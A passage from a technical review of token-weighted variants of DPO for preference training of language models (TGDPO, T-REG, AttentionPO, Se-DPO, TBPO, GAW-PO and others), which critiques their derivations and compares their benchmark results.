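### The missing partition terms

The loss above leaves out the partition functions. If $m$ is the expression inside the sigmoid, the Bradley-Terry formula actually gives a probability of $\sigma(m+\delta)$, where

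$$\delta=\sum_{t\in y_w}\beta f_w(\hat r_t)\log Z(s_t)-\sum_{t\in y_l}\beta f_l(\hat r_t)\log Z(s_t).$$

Nobody can compute $\delta$, because it depends on the unknown true reward. Zhu and colleagues prove that it can be dropped. Since $\delta$ does not depend on the policy and the sigmoid is an increasing function, any change to the policy that raises $\sigma(m+\delta)$ also raises $\sigma(m)$, so the two functions have the same maxima.

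That is correct for a single pair. But training adds up the losses of many pairs, each with its own $\delta$, so dropping the offsets changes how much each pair counts relative to the others. The gradient of a pair's loss has a weight of $\sigma(-m-\delta)$ with the offset and $\sigma(-m)$ without it. At the start of training, when $m=0$, a pair with $\delta=2$ should get a weight of 0.12, but gets 0.5 if $\delta$ is left out.

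Leaving out the offset $\delta$ can also change the best policy. Suppose that three in four judges prefer response A to response B, and that the token weights are the same whichever response wins. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability that A wins is 75%, so $m+\delta\approx1.1$. If $\delta=2$, the correct margin $m$ is about −0.9, but training without the offset gives a margin of about 1.1. This moves the policy towards A when it should move towards B.

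Zhu and colleagues also use the theorem to show that their framework includes two earlier methods, and this reveals the problem. R-DPO adds a term to DPO's margin that corrects for response length. SimPO subtracts a fixed target margin. Neither addition depends on the policy, so under the theorem R-DPO would have the same solution as DPO, and SimPO's target margin would need no tuning. Yet when Zhu and colleagues searched for SimPO's best settings, they ended up with target margins from 0.5 to 3.0.

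Later papers treat the partition terms more cautiously. *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) acknowledges that the terms do not generally cancel when each token has its own coefficient, and describes its loss as an approximation. *TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the terms and trains a small add-on network to estimate them. This correction gives a token less credit if the winning response was already ahead before that token. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) applies its weights to the log-probability of the whole response, which leaves one partition function per prompt.

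TGDPO's loss may still work, but it is a heuristic, and the case for it depends on the experiments.

### A second objective inside the loss

The derivation requires a token to have one true reward in a given context, but TGDPO uses different functions for chosen and rejected responses, so the reward depends on the label. If both responses open with the same token and the DPO model gives it a reward of 0.6, the token's weight is 1.3 in the chosen response and 0.7 in the rejected one. The two contributions would cancel in DPO, because the pair contains no evidence about a token that both responses share, but in TGDPO the difference of 0.6 remains and pushes the token's probability up.

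Multiplying out the weights shows where that push comes from:

$$m=\beta\Big(\sum_{t\in y_w}\ell_t-\sum_{t\in y_l}\ell_t\Big)+\alpha\beta\Big(\sum_{t\in y_w}\hat r_t\,\ell_t+\sum_{t\in y_l}\hat r_t\,\ell_t\Big).$$

The first part is DPO's margin. The second part is large when, in both responses, the policy has raised the probability of tokens that the earlier DPO model favours and lowered the probability of tokens that model disfavours. Its value does not depend on which response won. TGDPO therefore combines ordinary DPO with a term that pushes the policy in the same direction as the earlier DPO model.

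In the example, this second part contributes 0.53 to the margin of 1.93. If the labels were swapped, DPO's margin would change sign but the 0.53 would not, so the new margin would be −0.87. The loss therefore gives the first response an 87% chance of beating the second, and the second a 30% chance of beating the first. These probabilities add up to 117%, but in a Bradley-Terry model they must add up to 100%.

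### Results in four settings

Zhu and colleagues trained three instruction-tuned models on UltraFeedback prompts. Each model wrote five responses to every prompt, an explicit reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a preference pair. The reward model was ArmoRM in three settings and PairRM in the fourth, which used Llama-3-8B. Training with each method took one pass over these fixed pairs. The table shows win rates in per cent, against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 and against older versions of GPT-4 on the other two benchmarks.

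| Model and labels | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, TGDPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, TGDPO | MT-Bench, DPO | MT-Bench, TGDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, PairRM | 41.7 | 43.9 | 30.4 | 34.3 | 37.5 | 41.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, ArmoRM | 40.8 | 42.5 | 36.2 | 40.5 | 46.3 | 45.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ArmoRM | 29.6 | 35.8 | 23.2 | 25.4 | 29.4 | 36.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ArmoRM | 40.8 | 43.0 | 26.4 | 30.7 | 43.1 | 46.9 |

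TGDPO had the higher win rate in eleven of the twelve comparisons. The exception was MT-Bench for Llama-3-8B with ArmoRM labels, where DPO won 46.3% and TGDPO 45.0%. DPO's average grade was also higher there, at 8.2 against 7.9. MT-Bench has only 80 questions with two turns each, so DPO's lead in win rate is about two judgements out of 160, and TGDPO's largest gain, 7.5 points for Llama-3.2-3B, is about twelve.

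The abstract reports gains of up to 7.5 points on MT-Bench and 6.2 on AlpacaEval 2, both with Llama-3.2-3B. In the other settings, the gain on AlpacaEval 2 was about two points, little more than the standard error of a single win rate. The gains on Arena-Hard ranged from 2.2 to 4.3 points, and their consistency is better evidence for TGDPO than the size of any one gain.

Zhu and colleagues report raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2. They don't correct them for response length or report the lengths, so longer answers could account for some of the gain.

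A rerun by other researchers, *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (Saini, Tang and colleagues, 2026), controls for length. It reports length-controlled win rates of 51.4% for TGDPO and 49.7% for DPO on Qwen2.5-7B, and 52.0% and 50.4% on Llama-3-8B. Each figure has a reported uncertainty of about 0.7 points, so the gains are small but may be real. On Arena-Hard, TGDPO led by 0.7 points on one model and 0.3 on the other, within the margin of error. However, the paper describes TGDPO as adding a KL penalty at each token, which fits an older method called TDPO better than the loss above, so it is unclear whether Saini and colleagues tested the same method.

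### How uneven the weights were

The hyperparameters make TGDPO's gains over DPO in the PairRM setting hard to explain. The DPO model that supplied the rewards had $\beta=0.01$, and $\alpha$ was 0.5. A token with a log-ratio of 1.2, like the first one in the example, would have a reward of 0.012 and a weight of 1.006. A weight of 1.3 would require a log-ratio of 60. With weights so close to 1, TGDPO should behave much like ordinary DPO with the same policy $\beta$, which was 0.1. But DPO with $\beta=0.1$ scored 34.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and 26.7% on Arena-Hard, while TGDPO scored 43.9% and 34.3%.

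Zhu and colleagues do not report how much the weights varied, and they do not explain this gap. Perhaps the DPO model's log-ratios were very large on some tokens. Small differences in weight could also matter more than they appear to, because much of the gradient from the chosen response cancels with the gradient from the rejected one.

The comparison is cleaner for the two smaller models, where DPO and TGDPO both used $\beta=0.1$ and the same learning rate. For Llama-3.2-3B, $\alpha$ was 2.0, so a log-ratio of 1.2 would give a weight of 1.24. The weights respond most strongly to the DPO model in this setting, which also has the largest gains on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, though not on Arena-Hard. It is also the setting where a weight could plausibly turn negative, which would happen for a chosen token with a log-ratio below −5.

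### Training until the loss converges

Developers usually stop DPO early because a lower training loss does not guarantee a better policy. Zhu and colleagues tested training without early stopping, using Llama-3-8B with PairRM labels. The starting model had win rates of 30.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and 21.4% on Arena-Hard.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, usual training | AlpacaEval 2, converged | Arena-Hard, usual training | Arena-Hard, converged |
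|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.7 | 30.7 | 30.4 | 17.9 |
| SimPO | 39.8 | 4.6 | 28.7 | 2.4 |
| TGDPO | 43.9 | 43.9 | 34.3 | 34.3 |

When trained to convergence, DPO lost all of its gain on AlpacaEval 2 and fell below the starting model on Arena-Hard, while SimPO's win rate fell almost to zero. TGDPO's loss had already levelled off by the end of one pass, so the experiment did not train it any further. Its scores did not change because its usual run and its converged run are the same run.

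The test therefore shows that TGDPO's policy is still good when its loss stops falling, which helps a developer decide when to stop training, but it doesn't show whether the policy would stay good after as much training as the converged DPO and SimPO policies received. With one label per pair, TGDPO's loss can usually keep falling as the margin grows, as DPO's can, so a second or third pass over the data might still over-optimise the policy.

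The loss curves are also hard to compare. On their conference poster, Zhu and colleagues report that DPO's training loss barely falls with its best hyperparameters, while TGDPO's falls steadily. Part of the difference comes from $\beta$, which was 0.01 in the best DPO run and 0.1 in TGDPO. Suppose that the total log-ratios of the two responses differ by 30. At $\beta=0.01$ the margin is 0.3 and the DPO loss is 0.55, not far below its starting value of 0.69. At $\beta=0.1$ the margin is 3 and the loss is 0.05 for the same policy. TGDPO can also reduce its loss by copying the DPO model's changes, regardless of which response won. A lower loss therefore doesn't indicate that the policy has learned the preferences better.

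Raising $\alpha$ made training converge sooner. With $\alpha=1.0$, the policy at step 60 scored 42.5% on AlpacaEval 2 and 33.9% on Arena-Hard. With $\alpha=2.0$, the policy at step 50 scored 43.3% and 34.3%, about the same as after a full pass with $\alpha=0.5$. At 128 pairs per step, 50 steps use 6,400 pairs, roughly a tenth of the 60,000 that Zhao and colleagues report for each dataset. This is strong evidence of faster learning in the second stage. The whole procedure takes more compute, because it requires training the DPO model first.

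### Where the token rewards came from

Zhu and colleagues tested how much the quality of the token rewards matters by taking them from two DPO models. The better model, with $\beta=0.01$, had win rates of 41.7% on AlpacaEval 2 and 30.4% on Arena-Hard. The weaker model, with $\beta=0.1$, had 34.8% and 26.7%. TGDPO scored 43.9% and 34.3% with rewards from the better model, and 42.8% and 34.3% with rewards from the weaker one.

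The TGDPO paper concludes that the method is robust to the quality of its token rewards. But a model that writes worse answers does not necessarily give worse token rewards. An ideal DPO model trained with a larger $\beta$ has proportionally smaller log-ratios, so its token rewards would be the same. The weaker model may write worse answers only because it moved less far from the reference model.

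It's also possible that the gains depend little on which tokens get which weights. Shuffling the rewards among the tokens of each response and training again would test this. If the gains disappeared, the token information would be responsible for them. Zhu and colleagues did not run this control.

In another experiment, the source of the token rewards mattered a great deal. Two TGDPO policies started from the same Llama-3-8B model, which had only had supervised fine-tuning. One was trained with DPO's token rewards and the other with SimPO's.

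| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0 | 6.2 | 16.3 |
| DPO | 9.9 | 10.2 | 19.5 |
| SimPO | 16.4 | 21.4 | 27.5 |
| TGDPO, DPO's rewards | 12.8 | 13.8 | 20.0 |
| TGDPO, SimPO's rewards | 26.9 | 25.3 | 31.9 |

Each TGDPO policy did better than the model that supplied its rewards, and using rewards from the better model produced the better policy. The gain of 10.5 points over SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 is the largest in the paper. However, the policy with SimPO's rewards also had a much weaker KL penalty ($\beta=0.01$ instead of 0.1) and a larger $\alpha$, so the rewards may not explain the whole difference. The gain is also not corrected for length, so it is unclear how much of it reflects better answers.

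### Generalisation, regularisation or a second round of training

A TGDPO policy learns from the same labels twice, once directly and once through the DPO model, while the baseline DPO policy learns from them only once. Extra training steps alone do not explain the gains, because DPO got worse when it trained for longer. But a fresh policy may benefit from a teacher already trained on the data. The second part of the margin is a form of teaching, and the results with SimPO's rewards are consistent with this explanation.

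Zhao and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from a baseline whose token weights came from the policy itself after a short period of ordinary DPO and then stayed frozen, so no fully trained teacher was involved. With PairRM labels, these weights raised DPO's win rate only from 41.7% to 42.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 30.4% to 31.2% on Arena-Hard. The weights followed a different formula from TGDPO's, so the comparison is at most suggestive. A more direct test would start a second DPO run from the reference model and add the teaching term as a separate loss, without token weights.

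Regularisation could also play a part. TGDPO's margin includes the policy's agreement with the DPO model, so it grows faster than DPO's margin as the policy moves in the same direction as that model. For the same policy in the worked example, the pair's weight in the gradient is 0.13 with TGDPO and 0.20 with DPO. Pairs like this one therefore stop contributing much to training earlier, which would limit how far the policy drifts and could explain why its answers are still good when the loss levels off. Checking this would require the final distance from the reference model, or win rates for DPO and TGDPO at equal distances, and Zhu and colleagues report neither.

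A higher win rate on new prompts is generalisation in the sense of better responses, whatever the mechanism, as long as it doesn't come from longer responses. The experiments provide modest evidence of this kind of generalisation. Because all the tests are on chat benchmarks, they provide no evidence about ranking unseen responses or transfer to other kinds of task. Zhu and colleagues expect their method to help with safety, honesty and fairness too, but they tested only helpfulness.

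## Other ways to weight tokens in the DPO loss

TGDPO takes its token weights from an earlier DPO model. Other methods also learn from preference pairs and treat tokens unequally, but get the token signal from prompts, attention, gradients or the policy's own progress. Some were also tested on mathematics, code and summarisation, where TGDPO has no results.

TDPO, from 2024, uses no token reward. As Nguyen and colleagues explain, it puts a KL penalty on every next-token choice and scores each token by its advantage over the reference model's average choice. With $\ell_t$ again for a token's log-ratio, the margin inside the DPO loss becomes

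$$m=\beta\Big(\sum_{t\in y_w}\ell_t-\sum_{t\in y_l}\ell_t\Big)+\beta\,(K_w-K_l),$$

where $K_w$ and $K_l$ add up the KL divergence between the reference model and the policy at each position of the two responses. All tokens still have the same weight. A second version scales the KL term.

TIS-DPO, also from 2024, weights each token by how much its probability differs between two models. These can be one model under different prompts, or a DPO model and a second one trained with the labels swapped, a pair that AlignDistil also uses. A token in the chosen response gets a high weight if it is much more probable under the first model than under the second, and a token in the rejected response gets one if it is much less probable.

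Neither method has performed consistently when other researchers have run it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues found in *T-REG* (2024) that both versions of TDPO scored 1.6 to 4.6 points lower than ordinary DPO in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

### Tokens that both responses share

A rejected response is rarely wrong from start to finish. Suppose the chosen solution to a problem reads "12 × 3 = 36, plus 4 makes 40" and the rejected one reads "12 × 3 = 36, minus 4 makes 32". DPO's upward and downward gradients on the shared opening cancel. DPO then raises the probability of "4 makes" after "plus" and lowers it after "minus". Because the network represents these two contexts similarly, each change also affects the other context.

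The downward push can be stronger than the upward one. *GAW-PO* notes that the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the network's output scores is proportional in size to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. If "makes" has a probability of 0.9 in the chosen response and 0.5 in the rejected one, the push down is five times as strong as the push up. The chosen response can then lose probability because of a token the rejected response got right.

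DPO's loss can improve even as the chosen response becomes less probable. *GAW-PO* cites three groups, led by Pal, Pang and Razin, that saw this in practice, particularly when the two responses differed in only a few tokens. Pal's and Pang's groups added a term to the loss that rewards a higher probability for the chosen response. Razin's group removed pairs whose responses had similar representations.

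The added term does not always help. When Zhou and colleagues tried it with Llama-3-8B, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 47.0% to 46.0%, and the win rate on Arena-Hard fell from 35.9% to 32.7%. They suspect that the term also raises the probability of poor tokens in the chosen response. The chosen response is only one of many good answers, so a fall in its probability may also be harmless if the lost probability goes to the others.

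### Rewards from two prompts

T-REG gets token rewards from the starting model by giving it two prompts. Both contain the response and ask for a rewrite. One asks for a version that is more helpful, correct, coherent and concise, and the other asks for a worse version. T-REG never generates the rewrites. It measures how probable each token of the original response is under each prompt and sets

$$\hat r_t=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x_{\mathrm{better}},y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x_{\mathrm{worse}},y_{<t})}\right)-\tfrac12 .$$

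If the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, the reward is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) − 0.5 = 0.25. Equal probabilities give a reward of zero, and the reward always stays between −0.5 and 0.5. The calculation takes two passes through the model and no extra training.

The rewards enter the loss as an added term:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\alpha\beta g\sum_{t\in y_w,\,y_l}\hat r_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

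Here $g=\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$ is the weight that the pair already has in DPO's gradient, which T-REG treats as a constant. Zhou and colleagues present the new term as a regulariser that makes tokens with positive rewards more probable and tokens with negative rewards less probable. But if we add its gradient to DPO's, the total is

$$-\beta g\Big[\sum_{t\in y_w}(1+\alpha\hat r_t)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t)-\sum_{t\in y_l}(1-\alpha\hat r_t)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t)\Big].$$

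These token weights are the same as TGDPO's, except that the rewards come from a different source and the weight for the pair is slightly different. The researchers tried values of $\alpha$ up to 0.5, which keeps the weights between 0.75 and 1.25, so they never change whether DPO pushes a token's probability up or down.

The experiments used UltraFeedback pairs built the same way as TGDPO's, with ArmoRM labels. The table shows win rates in per cent, length-corrected on AlpacaEval 2 (AE) and uncorrected on Arena-Hard (AH).

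| Model and base method | AE, base | AE, with T-REG | AH, base | AH, with T-REG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 47.0 | 50.8 | 35.9 | 40.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, SimPO | 52.5 | 53.8 | 33.1 | 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, DPO | 68.9 | 70.3 | 58.6 | 60.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B, SimPO | 73.5 | 74.5 | 63.0 | 64.2 |

T-REG improved all eight figures, mostly by one or two points. Two variants tested on Llama-3-8B help explain the larger gains there. Without the factor $g$, the added term no longer reweights tokens, and the win rates were 48.0% and 35.1%, close to plain DPO. Replacing the prompted token rewards with a DPO model's gave 49.8% and 36.9%, so the prompts made a clear difference only on Arena-Hard.

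Zhou and colleagues argue that better credit assignment improves generalisation. Their evidence for better credit assignment is three example tokens, and they acknowledge that they have no quantitative test of token rewards. In one example, where the correct answer was "one dog", DPO gave a wrong answer a positive reward and T-REG gave it a negative one. The evidence for generalisation comes only from the two chat benchmarks.

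### Weights from attention and from input gradients

AttentionPO, the method in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, has the starting model judge each pair. The model reads both responses and answers "A" or "B". The attention that this one-token verdict pays to each response token in the last layer, averaged over both orders of presentation, becomes the token's weight $a_t$. The weights of a response add up to 1, and the margin is

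$$m=\beta\,|y_w|\sum_{t\in y_w}a_t\,\ell_t-\beta\,|y_l|\sum_{t\in y_l}a_t\,\ell_t ,$$

with $|y|$ for the number of tokens. Attention-based credit in PPO divides up a reward model's score in much the same way. Models tend to attend heavily to the first token whatever it is, so AttentionPO resets that token to an even share.

The resulting weights are very uneven. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, chosen responses averaged 357 tokens, and the heaviest token in each had on average about 9% of the total weight, over 30 times an even share. Words of judgement such as "Yes" and "False" and negations such as "doesn't" ranked high. The paper bounds the distance between AttentionPO's solution and the true optimum of its weighted objective, but the bound is informative only when the weights are close to equal.

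With the instruction-tuned model, AttentionPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from DPO's 49.0% to 60.8%, but its win rate on Arena-Hard was lower than DPO's (52.1% against 54.0%). With a Llama-3-8B that had only had supervised fine-tuning, AttentionPO did slightly worse than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 (21.6% against 22.9%) and much better on Arena-Hard (49.7% against 38.5%). The large gain moved from one benchmark to the other when the starting model changed, so it is hard to attribute to better credit assignment.

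Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization*, measure importance with gradients. Their method, TI-DPO, takes the model's most confident prediction at the end of a response and computes how strongly it depends on each earlier token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token at the network's input. If $I_t$ is the size of that gradient as a share of the total, the weight is

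$$w_t=\lambda I_t+(1-\lambda)P_t ,$$

where $P_t$ is a bell curve centred on the middle of the response. The curve is meant to offset the tendency of language models to neglect the middle of a text. TI-DPO also has the policy generate an additional response during training and penalises it for being closer to the rejected response than to the chosen one, so it does not rely purely on fixed data.

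A weakness of using the gradient is that a token can matter a great deal for predicting the next word without mattering to a judge. The size of the gradient also does not show whether the token is good or bad. Yang and colleagues report that TI-DPO had the best average among the methods they compared, 62.3, with 67.0 on the coding test HumanEval, 62.0 on TruthfulQA and 75.7 on the instruction-following test IFEval. Others have not reproduced this advantage. In *GAW-PO*, TI-DPO without the additional response averaged 40.9 over 11 benchmarks, against 41.0 for DPO. In the AttentionPO experiments, it scored far below DPO and barely above the untrained starting models, which may mean that the settings were too weak for it to learn much.

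### Weights that change during training

T-REG, AttentionPO and TI-DPO all derive their token signal from the model or the text, and none includes a check on whether the important tokens change as the policy learns. Zhao and colleagues tracked token rewards in a small Qwen model during ordinary DPO and compared the 20% of tokens with the largest rewards, positive or negative, at an early and a late stage. The two sets overlapped by 56%, compared with about 20% expected by chance. In a separate run of their own method, Se-DPO, the most heavily weighted tokens early on and at the end overlapped by only 33.6%.

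Se-DPO recomputes the weights at every step. For each token it takes the size of the current reward, $|\hat r_t|$, and the entropy of the reference model's prediction, $H_t$. High entropy marks places where the log-ratio is noisy. A tiny network $f_\phi$ turns the two numbers into a weight, which Se-DPO rescales so that the weights in each response average 1:

$$c_t=\frac{f_\phi(|\hat r_t|,H_t)}{\mathrm{mean}_{k}\,f_\phi(|\hat r_k|,H_k)},\qquad m=\sum_{t\in y_w}c_t\,\hat r_t-\sum_{t\in y_l}c_t\,\hat r_t .$$

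The network trains along with the policy, on the same loss. For roughly the first 4% of training, all weights are 1, because the rewards are still close to zero.

In the three-token example, the chosen response has token rewards of 0.6, −0.2 and 0.4. If entropy is equal everywhere and the weight is proportional to $|\hat r_t|$, these tokens get weights of 1.5, 0.5 and 1.0. The rejected response's tokens, with rewards of −0.5, 0.3 and −0.4, get weights of 1.25, 0.75 and 1.0. This weighting raises the margin from 1.4 to 2.0. It gives the most weight to the tokens that training has already moved the most, so it can reinforce early mistakes as well as early successes.

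With Llama-3-8B and ArmoRM labels, Se-DPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from DPO's 38.2% to 47.4%, and the win rate on Arena-Hard from 36.2% to 43.3%. Its answers were about a fifth longer. In a test on a smaller model, training took 7% more time than DPO. But Se-DPO lowered the average MT-Bench grade from 8.2 to 6.9 with ArmoRM labels, and from 8.0 to 7.4 with PairRM labels. In the PairRM run, Se-DPO averaged over 9 for writing and role-play but only 3.9 for mathematics and 4.6 for coding. Without the same breakdown for DPO, it is unclear how much of that weakness comes from the method, but the low scores are a reason to test Se-DPO outside chat.

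The claim that fixed weights become outdated during training rests on the frozen-weight baseline described under TGDPO. With ArmoRM labels, that baseline had a raw win rate of 41.2% on AlpacaEval 2, against 50.6% for Se-DPO and 40.8% for DPO. Its weights were frozen after 4% of training, and weights from that early are a poor choice for the rest of the run. TGDPO's weights are also fixed, but they come from a fully trained DPO model, so this comparison does not show that they are outdated.

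### Comparing tokens instead of whole responses

DPO assumes that judges compare whole responses, and the weighting methods above keep that assumption. Nguyen and colleagues replace it. Their method, TBPO, supposes that there is a separate comparison at every position, between the $t$-th token of the chosen response and the $t$-th token of the rejected one, each following its own text:

$$P(y_t^w\succ y_t^l)=\sigma\big(Q(s_t^w,y_t^w)-Q(s_t^l,y_t^l)\big).$$

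$Q$ is the total reward to expect if the policy adds this token and the reference model writes the rest. As in DPO, a log-ratio and a partition function can stand in for the unknown reward. In its simplest form, the loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\ell_t^w-\ell_t^l+\log Z(s_t^w)-\log Z(s_t^l)\big]\Big),$$

where $T$ is the length of the shorter response. The experiments use a related family of loss curves that can put more or less emphasis on uncertain comparisons. One version, TBPO-Q, estimates $\log Z$ with an add-on network. Another, TBPO-A, uses advantages in place of $Q$, which turns the correction into a difference of KL divergences.

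Moving the sigmoid inside the sum changes how much weight each token gets in the gradient. In the three-token example, leaving out the $Z$ terms, the margins are 1.1, −0.5 and 0.8, and the weights are 0.25, 0.62 and 0.31 before the division by $T$. DPO would give every token a weight of 0.20. TBPO gives the most weight to the second position, where the margin favours the rejected token.

TBPO treats the rejected response as the loser at every position after the two texts diverge, even if its only fault is its last line. Whether it should is debatable, because the label ranks whole responses, not individual tokens. The tokens it compares may be unrelated, and the loss excludes any text beyond the length of the shorter response. Nguyen and colleagues prove that an ideal model trained this way reaches the optimal policy, but the proof assumes that preferences follow the token-level formula.

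The results are still some of the better evidence for transfer. The policies were trained on UltraFeedback pairs, then evaluated on the six Open LLM Leaderboard tests. The table shows the average score across the six and the score on GSM8K, the mathematics test.

| Method | Mistral-7B, average | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Llama-3-8B, average | Llama-3-8B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.59 | 18.49 | 63.82 | 68.67 |
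| DPO | 59.30 | 34.87 | 66.24 | 74.20 |
| TDPO | 58.41 | 28.65 | 67.91 | 75.10 |
| TIS-DPO | 59.66 | 34.42 | 66.82 | 75.12 |
| TBPO-Q | 60.95 | 39.34 | 70.38 | 78.92 |
| TBPO-A | 60.73 | 39.04 | 70.50 | 79.22 |

On Llama-3-8B, TBPO without the $Z$ correction averaged 68.37, so the token-level comparison and the correction each account for about half of full TBPO's lead over DPO. When the labels of 10% of the pairs were swapped, both versions still averaged more than 67, above DPO trained on clean labels.

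The researchers tested helpfulness and harmlessness on 200 held-out conversations from HH-RLHF, with two language models comparing each policy's reply to the one that people had preferred. TBPO-A won 96% of comparisons according to DeepSeek-V3 and 98% according to Llama-3-70B, compared with 88% and 86% for DPO and 87% and 91% for the starting model. Because the starting model already won about nine times out of ten, the test left little room for improvement. It also mixed helpfulness with harmlessness, so the gain may have little to do with safety.

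The researchers also tested the Llama policies on summarising 200 Reddit posts, a task absent from the preference training. Both versions of TBPO had higher length-controlled win rates than DPO, TDPO and TIS-DPO, and their summaries were shorter. This tests distribution shift more directly than the chat benchmarks do.

### Weakening the penalty on useful tokens

*GAW-PO* addresses shared tokens and falling probabilities directly. For each token of a rejected response, it estimates whether making that token less probable would also harm the chosen response. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the token's log-probability, which is the direction in which to change the network's parameters to make the token more probable. Let $g_{\mathrm{pair}}$ be the corresponding direction for the chosen response in the same pair, and $g_{\mathrm{all}}$ the average over all chosen responses. The score and the weight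 are

$$s_t=\max\big(\langle g_t,g_{\mathrm{pair}}\rangle,\;\langle g_t,g_{\mathrm{all}}\rangle\big),\qquad w_t=\sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{k}|s_k|}\right).$$

If the inner product for a rejected token is positive, a step that makes the token less probable tends to make the chosen response less probable too, so the token gets a small weight. The score is divided by its largest absolute value in the response, which keeps the weights between 0.27 and 0.73. The loss therefore penalises every rejected token less than DPO does, while chosen tokens keep a weight of 1.

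This imbalance itself discourages falling probabilities. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and training lowers the log-probability of each response by 10. DPO's margin does not change, but if every rejected token has a weight of 0.49, about the average in the experiments, the margin falls by 0.51 and the loss rises. The imbalance also tends to raise the probabilities of tokens in a shared opening, because their two contributions to the margin no longer cancel.

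The experiments started from Olmo-3-7B, a fully open model, and used 209,000 preference pairs. The table averages the paper's benchmark scores within each domain.

| Domain | DPO, $\beta=0.1$ | GAW-PO, $\beta=0.1$ | GAW-PO, $\beta=0.002$ | Equal weights, $\beta=0.002$ | Random weights, $\beta=0.002$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (4 tests) | 23.9 | 24.3 | 30.8 | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| Reasoning (2) | 52.9 | 55.5 | 66.6 | 65.0 | 64.1 |
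| Code (3) | 49.9 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 48.8 | 44.7 |
| Question answering (2) | 50.1 | 48.8 | 52.5 | 51.4 | 51.3 |
| All 11 | 41.0 | 42.0 | 47.8 | 45.7 | 44.5 |

At $\beta=0.1$, GAW-PO's largest gains were 4.4 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles, and 3.4 on LiveCodeBench. In mathematics, it gained 1.7 points on MATH and 1.1 on the 2024 AIME contest but lost 0.4 on the 2025 AIME and 0.7 on Omega. In question answering, it gained 1.0 on MMLU but lost 3.5 on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. GAW-PO used a learning rate five times that of the DPO baseline. When both methods used the higher rate, they performed similarly at large $\beta$, so the learning rate may explain much of the one-point lead.

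The stronger result comes from weakening the KL penalty. DPO did best at about $\beta=0.02$ and collapsed at 0.002. GAW-PO had its best average at 0.002, and it beat every DPO setting in the sweep. The last two columns of the table show controls of a kind that TGDPO lacked. Giving every rejected token the same weight of 0.489 kept most of the benefit, so much of GAW-PO's stability comes from penalising rejected responses less. Choosing the tokens by gradient added 2.1 points on average, with 6 points for code and none for mathematics, where random weights did as well.

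Computing the weights took 63 GPU-hours, about one and a half times as long as a training run, but the same weights can be reused for any number of runs. A program can check the answers to all the tests, so the results don't depend on a judge's taste, but the tests don't measure how the method affects ordinary conversation or safety.

### The methods side by side

The gains below come from different models, benchmarks and settings, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. LC means length-controlled win rate. T-REG, AttentionPO and Se-DPO have results only on chat benchmarks close to their training data. This is only partly true of GAW-PO, because its training pairs also include tasks with checkable answers.

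| Method | Source of the token signal | Extra models | Tasks tested | Outside the training domain | Gain over DPO, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDPO | KL divergence at each token | None | Chat, knowledge, reasoning (re-runs) | Yes | −0.9 and +1.7, average of six tests |
| TIS-DPO | Two contrasting models | Two, or one with two prompts | Knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code (re-runs) | Yes | +0.4 and +0.6, average of six tests |
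| T-REG | Starting model under two prompts | None | Chat | No | +3.8 and +1.4, AlpacaEval 2 LC |
| AttentionPO | Starting model's attention when judging | None | Chat | No | +11.8 and −1.3, AlpacaEval 2 LC |
| TI-DPO | Input gradients and position | None | Code, truthfulness, instruction following | Yes | −0.1, average of 11 tests (re-run) |
| Se-DPO | Policy's current token rewards and reference entropy | Tiny weighting network | Chat | No | +3.6 to +9.8, AlpacaEval 2 raw |
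| TBPO | Comparison at each position | None, or a small add-on network | Chat, knowledge, reasoning, harmlessness, summaries | Yes | +1.4 to +4.3, average of six tests |
| GAW-PO | Agreement between gradients | Adapter for computing gradients | Mathematics, reasoning, code, question answering | Partly | +1.0, average of 11 tests |

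## Dense rewards tested at equal compute

A dense reward takes extra computation, which a developer could instead use for more training with an ordinary reward. The most thorough test of this trade-off comes from mathematics, where training needs no preference labels. The model writes a solution, a program called a verifier compares the final answer with the known one, and the reward is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

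GRPO, the algorithm that Wiliński and colleagues and Qi and colleagues used with learned rewards, is widely used for such problems. It samples a group of solutions to each problem and gives solution $g$, with reward $R_g$, the advantage

$$A_g=\frac{R_g-\bar R}{\mathrm{std}(R)+\epsilon},$$

where $\bar R$ is the group's average reward, $\mathrm{std}(R)$ is its standard deviation, and the tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If two solutions out of eight are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in a solution has the same advantage, so when a solution fails in its last line, training makes the sound lines before it less probable too. If all eight solutions are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the update.

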